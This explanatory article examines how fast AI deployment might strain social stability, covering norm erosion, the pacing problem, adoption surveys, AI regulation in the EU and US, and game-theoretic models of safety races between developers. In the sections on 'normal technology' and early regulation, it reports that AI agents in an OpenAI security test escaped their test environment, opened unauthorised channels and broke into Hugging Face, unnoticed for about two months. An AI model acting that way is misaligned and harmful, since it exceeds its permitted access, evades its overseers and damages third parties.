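# How rapid AI deployment could affect social stability

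## What would it mean for AI to destabilise a society?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could destabilise a society by reducing its capacity to settle disputes peacefully. Some writers on AI governance, the study of how societies direct and regulate AI, argue that competing firms and states may put AI into use before people have settled how to use it, and before courts, schools and regulators can cope. A society could then lose some of that capacity. Much of the field's literature instead concerns harm that an investigator could trace to one system or one user, such as a medical chatbot that gives bad advice or a fraudster who clones a voice.

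The argument depends on deployment, which means putting an AI system into real use. A hospital that trains a model on old X-rays deploys it only when radiologists start using its scores to rank patients. A company can keep a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) inside a laboratory with little effect on anyone's job or trust in the news, while a much weaker model used in every office can change both.

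### Stability, norms and institutions

Social stability is a society's ability to handle conflict and change through accepted rules, without widespread disorder or the loss of basic functions. When a town's largest employer closes, residents may march, sue and vote out the mayor, but the town is still stable if the buses keep running and the new mayor takes office. A stable society can also be unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists discrimination against women and minorities among the harmful rules that can last, and notes that corruption can survive even when it brings a society close to collapse. Old habits can also disappear without disorder, as when smoking in public without asking became unacceptable.

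A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Queuing at a bus stop is a norm, but brushing one's teeth is not, since people would do it whatever their neighbours did. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two beliefs behind a norm, that enough other people follow the rule and that enough of them think one ought to follow it. A norm can therefore weaken while everyone's private morals stay the same, if people come to doubt that enough others follow the rule or think one ought to.

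An institution is a lasting body or system of rules, such as a court, a university or an election, that people rely on to settle matters. Its parts include norms and, in a court, defined roles such as judge and clerk that depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* distinguishes what makes up an institution from what sustains it. Judges make up the US Supreme Court, while the public's acceptance of its authority sustains it. So a court can fail because it has too many cases for its judges or because people stop obeying its rulings, and more funding would help only with the caseload.

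Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it moves more slowly or carefully than its rivals. A baker who wants to close on Sundays feels this pressure if a rival across the street opens that day. It can arise even if the baker isn't greedy and the rival isn't hostile.

### Strain, backlash and breakdown

AI "destabilising" a society can mean very different things, and evidence for a mild form does not establish a severe one.

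Institutions under strain keep working, but more slowly or with less public trust. Researchers could measure strain using the median time from filing a lawsuit to judgment, the hours university staff spend on each suspected case of cheating, vacancies among safety inspectors, and surveys of trust in courts or newspapers. They would need a baseline for each figure, because if a backlog was already growing at the same rate for ten years before chatbots appeared, its continued growth is not evidence that chatbots contributed to it.

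Backlash is lawful opposition to AI or to those who deploy it, through protests, strikes, boycotts, lawsuits and votes. Possible measures include protest turnout, lost sales, ballot results and bills in parliament. High numbers don't necessarily indicate instability, because people who take a grievance to an election still expect the election to settle it. A losing side's refusal to accept the result would be a better sign of instability.

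Breakdown means violence, widespread disregard of rules, or the failure of basic functions. It can be measured by deaths and injuries in riots, arson, the share of court orders that go unenforced, unpaid taxes, hours without electricity, and days on which hospitals turn away emergencies. One attack on a data centre is a crime, but attacks would amount to breakdown only if there were so many that police and courts could not contain them.

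Societies do not always move from strain to backlash to breakdown. A strained court can recover by hiring more judges, and a payment network could fail overnight with no protest beforehand. Anyone who predicts breakdown from evidence of strain or backlash needs to explain how one would lead to the other.

### Three ways AI might do it

Competition could lead firms and states to deploy AI sooner than they would if they decided together, and with fewer safeguards, such as tests, limits and monitoring. This would be a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others may do so. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms knew that serious harm was probable, though this is an opinion about how firms are likely to behave. Competition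 can also produce a race to the top, in which rivals raise their standards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

Norm erosion is the weakening of a social norm as violations become more common, less noticed or less condemned. AI could plausibly contribute to all three. It makes passable essays and forged photographs easy to produce, and people often cannot tell that they are machine-made or fake. A student who believes that half the class hands in machine-written work has less reason to write unaided, even if the belief is wrong. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) cite reduced trust in online sources as an example of a harm so diffuse that a court would struggle to hold any one company responsible.

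Finally, institutions might not keep up. Scholars call the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and practices that govern it the pacing problem. Microsoft has written that "the pace of AI development has outstripped the evolution of governance frameworks" (quoted in *Unmitigated?*, 2026, a review of how the largest companies respond to AI risks). Regulating faster would only partly solve this, because good rules need evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed. Waiting also means that repairs made after deployment will disrupt whatever has come to depend on the system.

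### Structural risk

None of these mechanisms requires malicious intent or a malfunction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call this kind of harm structural risk, meaning harm that arises because a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone applies a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm.

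Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this pushed governments that thought they were defending themselves towards war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended. They suggest thinking of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They apply the idea to nuclear deterrence. If AI helped a state to track its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

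Incentives also shape technology. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking, although commentators had first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

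The Uber case also shows why structural risk is hard to separate from other kinds. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a risk as structural when changing one person's behaviour would leave it basically unchanged. Here a single engineer who left the brake on might have saved a life, yet another team under the same pressure might have made the same choice the next month. Most real harms mix carelessness, malice and incentives, so it is more useful to ask how structure contributed to a harm than to classify the harm as structural or not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks), defines the category more narrowly, as harm that nobody intends and whose cause extends over so long a period that, in principle, people have plenty of time to respond. Critics of rapid deployment worry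 that the time is short, or that institutions cannot use it.

### Two firms and a longer test

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of competitive pressure from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and its name comes from Albert Tucker's story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

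Suppose instead that two firms, A and B, have each finished an AI assistant. Each can test it for three more months or release it now. If both test, both products are sound and the firms split the market, earning 3 each. If both release now, both products are faulty and the firms split the market, earning 1 each. A firm that releases while its rival is still testing takes most of the customers and earns 5, and the rival earns 0. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

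| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A earns 0 by testing and 1 by releasing. A therefore earns more by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and earn 1, though both would prefer to have tested and earned 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. A firm that switched to testing alone would drop from 1 to 0.

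The textbook labels for these payoffs are T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S produce the same result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* shows, but people dispute whether the payoffs in an AI race follow that order. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AGI is so risky, and makes rivals so much more likely to race, that it is not in the racer's own interest. If so, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

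With these payoffs, each firm does better by releasing without testing, however much it trusts the other to test. If A believes that B will test with probability *p*, testing earns A an expected 3*p*, while releasing earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is larger for every *p*. Now suppose that customers can compare the products and penalise an untested one when the other has been tested, so that T falls from 5 to 2. Releasing then earns 1 + *p*, and testing is better whenever *p* exceeds one half. The game now has two stable outcomes, both firms testing and both releasing, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

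Bicchieri argues that where people recognise a norm of cooperation, it changes what they prefer, and a prisoner's dilemma becomes a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. The effects of competition therefore depend partly on norms, since an industry may return to a prisoner's dilemma if companies stop expecting each other to test. Law can also change the payoffs. Drug companies benefit from speed too, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make firms bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

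The table leaves out the public, and a contest that hurts the firms may help everyone else. A price war has the same structure, and shoppers gain from it. The table also assumes that the firms meet only once, whereas real firms meet repeatedly and can respond to a rival's haste or restraint, which gives cooperation a better chance. It also treats testing as all or nothing, when firms can do more or less of it and may cut too much without realising.

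### What different evidence can establish

A formal model such as this one shows what follows from its assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more elaborate model, in which two profit-seeking firms decide whether to pause or race while a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. When neither firm is ahead, they pause if their systems are only a little beyond what safety research can handle, and race if the systems are far beyond it. The result shows which quantities to look for, but it does not transfer easily to norm erosion, where the damage falls mostly on bystanders and gives the firms no such reason to stop.

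*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people played a simplified AI race. They chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the most robust was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker, because the coefficient for race position was statistically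 significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct, but it cannot establish how a company with lawyers, investors and a reputation would behave, and the players' choices put no bystander at risk.

Field data come from actual use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 software tools that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, can use to do things such as send emails or change databases. It described the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical" as of March 2026. Such data can show that something has happened and how often, but AI usually arrives alongside other changes, so isolating its effect requires comparison with places or periods that had less of it. Bengio and colleagues also note that scarce incident reporting makes it hard to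 know whether companies' safety practices reduce risk at all, so a lack of recorded harm is weak reassurance.

Historical comparison is the only way to observe a whole society respond to a new technology over decades. Its weakness is that writers can choose cases that fit their expectations. A writer who expects trouble can pick the railways of 1914, whose role historians still dispute, and an optimist can pick the Montreal Protocol, under which states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A past case can show that an outcome is possible, but estimating how likely it is would require counting the technologies that spread quickly without causing upheaval, which fewer historians study.

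## Is AI spreading faster than societies can adapt?

Writers who worry about rapid deployment usually assume that AI is spreading faster than people can change their laws, habits and workplaces. The speed of the spread is easier to check than the speed of adaptation. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request, reached a mass public with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, 61.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used such systems, up from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) takes these figures from a quarterly online survey of a representative sample. The survey asks people with jobs whether they use generative AI at work and whether they use it elsewhere, and a yes to either question counts them as users. The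 figures therefore count someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who works with one all day.

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used AI in the second quarter of 2026, one percentage point more than in the previous quarter, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The average was 28.8 per cent in the global North and 16.2 per cent in the global South, and the gap had widened. *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes how Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage data that its products send back, and adjusts for the market shares of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The result for the United States was 33.0 per cent, as Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026) reports. That is little more than half of what Bick and colleagues found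 by asking people. Both methods show steady growth, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one percentage.

Figures for firms vary even more. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Using the same data, Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the average over recent surveys had reached 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. Older figures are much lower, partly because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to "any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*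 (2026).

Other surveys found a far higher share. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Goldman Sachs found 86 per cent in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but the bank surveyed only alumni of its small-business programme.

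### Trying a tool and relying on it

Most of the headline figures count firms that have only tried AI together with firms that have rebuilt work such as billing around it, though only the first group can easily drop it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful here because Gallup asks a random sample of US employees how often they use AI at work. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the same economists as the survey of American adults, also helps separate light use from heavy use, as does TechInformed (2026), which reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate of the hours people spend with AI.

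| Group | Any use | Heavier use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employees, August 2026 | 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year | 16% use it daily | Gallup |
| US workers, early to mid 2026 | 45% use generative AI for their jobs | 5.2% of all work hours go on using it | Equitable Growth, TechInformed |
| Firms in four countries, published February 2026 | 69% use AI | Executives average 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |
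| Goldman Sachs alumni firms, August 2026 | 86% use AI | 15% have fully integrated it into core operations | The Tribune |

The economists who ran the US worker survey call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but more than half of the people who perform a task used AI for it in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks. Effects on firms have also been small. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though they expected some over the next three.

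Equitable Growth also reports that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that light use may deepen as people learn. Light use can also do damage. A student who turns to a chatbot twice a year, when essays are due, adds almost nothing to total hours of use, but if most students do this, a university that marks essays has a problem. Firms have also been slow to make even simple adjustments. About 74 per cent of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who use AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it.

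### Electricity, computers and the internet

Generative AI has gained users faster than personal computers or the internet did. About 55 per cent of working-age Americans used it in the third quarter of 2025, not quite three years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent of US adults three years after the first mass-market model, and about 30 per cent of Americans were online in 1998, three years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic.

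Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that comparison with the personal computer in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A PC was expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can open a chatbot for free. The comparison also ignores how much people use each technology. In August 2024, when 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. They think AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC did when measured by hours of use.

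Electricity is an example of a technology whose effects came slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric power had no clear effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers that each industry had to find by experiment. Homes were also slow to get electricity, and only about half of American households had it by 1925. Part of that delay came from laying cables, which AI companies do not need to do, so electricity is a better guide to how long organisations take to change than to how quickly a free app can reach people.

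### Is AI a normal technology?

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI could have enormous effects, as electricity and the internet did, but they expect those effects to take decades. The paper distinguishes invention (new AI methods, such as language models), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through a society). Invention can happen very quickly. Product development is slower where mistakes could cause serious harm, which is why self-driving cars took over two decades. Diffusion is slowest, because firms must rearrange work, and laws and norms may have to change.

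"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety concerns slow the spread of AI most where errors can hurt people. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. Hospitals that have had such a failure are cautious about the next tool, and regulators add their own limits.

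Data from 2026 support a good deal of this. Based on how much of the work AI could do, researchers predicted that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 per cent do. Equitable Growth links such shortfalls to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. In May 2026, according to Gallup, only 14 per cent of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. However, the share of work hours spent using AI was 5.2 per cent early in 2026, already above the top of the range the essay gave for August 2024. This is fast growth from a low base, and it is as consistent with a process lasting decades as with one lasting ten years.

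The essay is less convincing about where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so slow diffusion also slows harm. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal security test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the agents had opened unauthorised channels in May and that OpenAI noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. This harm arose in testing, so caution about adopting AI at hospitals or banks could not have prevented it.

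*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, raises another objection, about scale. It accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety matters and that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a poor guide to practical usefulness. But it argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and that "normal" is therefore a misleading word. Figures on present use cannot settle this disagreement about where AI will end up.

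In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace. They give more weight than before to reform. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious changes to keep serving their purpose, and argue that people who point out that clinical trials will delay new medicines should also ask how trials could run faster. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to work on such questions.

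The argument that AI spreads only as fast as institutions can adapt is strongest where the people who adopt AI are the same people who must adapt to it. A hospital chooses when to switch on an AI system, so it can wait until it is ready. A university has no such choice when its students start using chatbots, and neither does a court when litigants send it machine-written filings. Students and litigants can start using AI in an afternoon, but universities and courts need years to adjust. These cases, which are hard to see in average adoption rates, give the best support to the premise that AI spreads faster than societies can adapt.

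### Why rules come late

Scholars have described the gap between technology and rules for more than a century. The sociologist William Ogburn called it cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and machines change first, and the related customs and laws follow later, sometimes much later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but courts kept applying liability rules suited to small workshops, and states began passing workers' compensation laws only around 1910. The pacing problem is a more recent name for much the same gap. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others applied it to fields such as biotechnology in a 2011 book.

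Legislators may not be able to close the lag Ogburn described just by acting faster. David Collingridge gave a reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested, people have built their lives around it, and change is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is similar to the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI, though Collingridge put more weight on how slow and expensive late changes are.

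Steam boilers are an example of safety rules lagging behind a technology for decades. Torreggiani and colleagues cite the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who found that steam-age industrialists opposed rules by arguing that rapid innovation would make them obsolete. Deadly explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. In the United States, Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838 but gave inspectors no clear standard to apply, and boats kept exploding. A stricter law in 1852 limited boiler pressure and required tests and licensed engineers. Rules for factory boilers came much later. Massachusetts wrote detailed ones in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

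Social media companies grew for about two decades before courts held them to account in the same way. Facebook started in 2004, and juries did not return landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube until 2026. Internal documents that emerged in American court cases indicate that companies knew their products were harming young people. Torreggiani and colleagues say that with both boilers and social media, those who moved first got the benefits while people with little say suffered the harms.

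The two chosen cases suit the argument. Aviation would suit it less, because the US government began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926, before most Americans had ever flown. The boiler case is also limited as evidence about social order, because boilers killed people for most of a century without ever threatening to bring down industrial societies.

### How quickly lawmakers have acted on AI

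The European Union began regulating AI early, but its rules still took years to apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Parliament and the member governments reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025.

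The Commission could enforce those duties on developers only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By then, according to Heute, Microsoft had estimated that 49.6 per cent of working-age people in France used generative AI.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would supervise those companies.

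The US Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. That month, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with power to stop dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its provisions would begin only after 18 months. The share of US firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points in less than a year, so AI use could grow considerably before those provisions begin.

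States have moved faster. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A Texas law that took effect the same day bans, among other things, AI built with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. New York passed its own frontier AI law in 2025, and its requirements start in January 2027. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

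### The worry about acting too soon

Rules written early can entrench the wrong approach. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress wrote it when online discussion took place mostly on message boards. Two decades later, it still protected companies whose software chose what billions of people saw, and those companies had become powerful defenders of it. The EU nearly made a similar mistake with the AI Act. If it had passed the 2021 draft quickly, its detailed AI law would have included almost nothing about the general-purpose models that most people now mean by "AI".

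California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this argument in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier and tougher bill on frontier AI. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider it a credible concern that rules for high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy", and they think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Delay can also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues complain of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

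Brookings' *Putting on the brakes*, published before the generative AI boom, argued that public unease would slow adoption and give governments time to prepare. It cited surveys in which over 70 per cent of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The argument has held up better for cars than for chatbots, which people can try without risking their lives and which huge numbers have adopted without waiting for regulation.

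Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to reverse. A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, like California's, fits that advice fairly well. Legislators can repeal it without severely disrupting the industry, and in the meantime it produces evidence they would need for stronger rules. But it restrains companies very little during that time, and companies can report only the incidents they detect. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to find out that its agents were using unauthorised channels.

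## Why would competitors deploy AI faster than they think wise?

Companies could slow down without a law, and some of their leaders say they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also preferred that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*.

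The prisoner's dilemma explains the problem in its simplest form, with two firms and one choice each. Models of AI races add factors such as the size of a firm's lead, the possibility of a disaster that hurts the racers themselves, and the chance to react to a rival. Most of them treat building an AI system and deploying it as one step, so they explain why firms rush in general better than why they rush a particular product.

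### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise causes a disaster.

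Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival succeeding. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the leader has safety *s* and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake, and winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader's safety in equilibrium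 is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In a model of two teams racing to build AI, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity, the share of a win's value that a team loses if its rival wins safely instead, is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to move. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent, even though neither team has become less able or less informed. The runner-up now has less to lose by risking disaster to win, so the leader has to cut safety and go faster to stay ahead.

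Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 67% |
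| Every capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position in the race has to choose one safety level for every situation. Cutting safety a little makes it slightly more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely in all the races it would have won anyway. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see that a small cut will decide the race. Close races are the most common in this model, and the extra safety when a team has a wide lead doesn't offset the extra danger in close ones, because a leader can't be more than completely safe.

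More information sometimes lowers the risk. In the column for an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know both teams' capabilities are safer than two that know only their own, because a weak team takes large risks when it doesn't know that its rival is also weak. Adding teams usually raises the risk, and the risk falls when capability matters more than haste.

Much of Armstrong and colleagues' result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond to a rival's choice. The second, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that every team gets zero after a disaster, so all are harmed equally. A team that expected to survive a rival's disaster might be less afraid of losing, but it would also have less reason to want the rival to be careful.

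### When reckless developers spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which costs money, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward faster. Developers earn some income from sales in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, with a probability that rises with the share of rounds in which it played UNSAFE. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers copy the strategies of those who earn more.

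The outcome depends on whether the prize is near. Suppose it is near enough to outweigh ordinary sales, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two developers who make the same choice finish together and split the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round as two safe developers if no setback occurs. The pair does better by being safe only if the probability of a setback exceeds one third.

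Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk of a setback is much higher. Per unit of time, a safe developer earns half a prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. Before setbacks, an unsafe developer earns 1.5 prizes against a safe one and 0.75 against another unsafe one, for a total of 2.25. Safe behaviour therefore earns more only if the risk of a setback exceeds 78 per cent.

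Han and colleagues call the range between 33 and 78 per cent the dilemma zone. In this range, developers would earn more if all of them were safe, but unsafe development takes over, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without a rule. Below 33 per cent, a safety rule would make them worse off, because it would slow everyone down to avoid a risk worth taking. The dilemma zone grows with more than two racers, because one reckless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones.

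When the prize is far away, regular sales matter more and safe developers usually do well. Regulation can then fail by discouraging risks that would raise average earnings. With Han and colleagues' figures, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unmonitored unsafe developers earn 2 each before setbacks. If the risk of a setback is below one half, the unsafe pair earns more on average, even in conditions where safe development spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in those conditions.

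That advice depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out customers, workers and bystanders. In an extended version of the model, the racers share each other's setbacks, but the model still omits harm to people outside the race, such as a university that struggles with machine-written essays. The range of conditions in which regulation backfires is therefore probably narrower than 33 per cent suggests.

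In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) reran the race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became rarer under almost all conditions, and there was less need for rules. On a regular grid, where every developer had the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed. The AI industry resembles the uneven network more than the grid, so a regulator might influence many firms by concentrating on the best-connected ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this only in simulations, and their developers never switched between safe and unsafe play in response to a rival's last move.

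### Three labs and a common rule

A lab may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals to a commercial prize, or because it gives too little weight to a danger that everyone shares. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two motives. It models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them.

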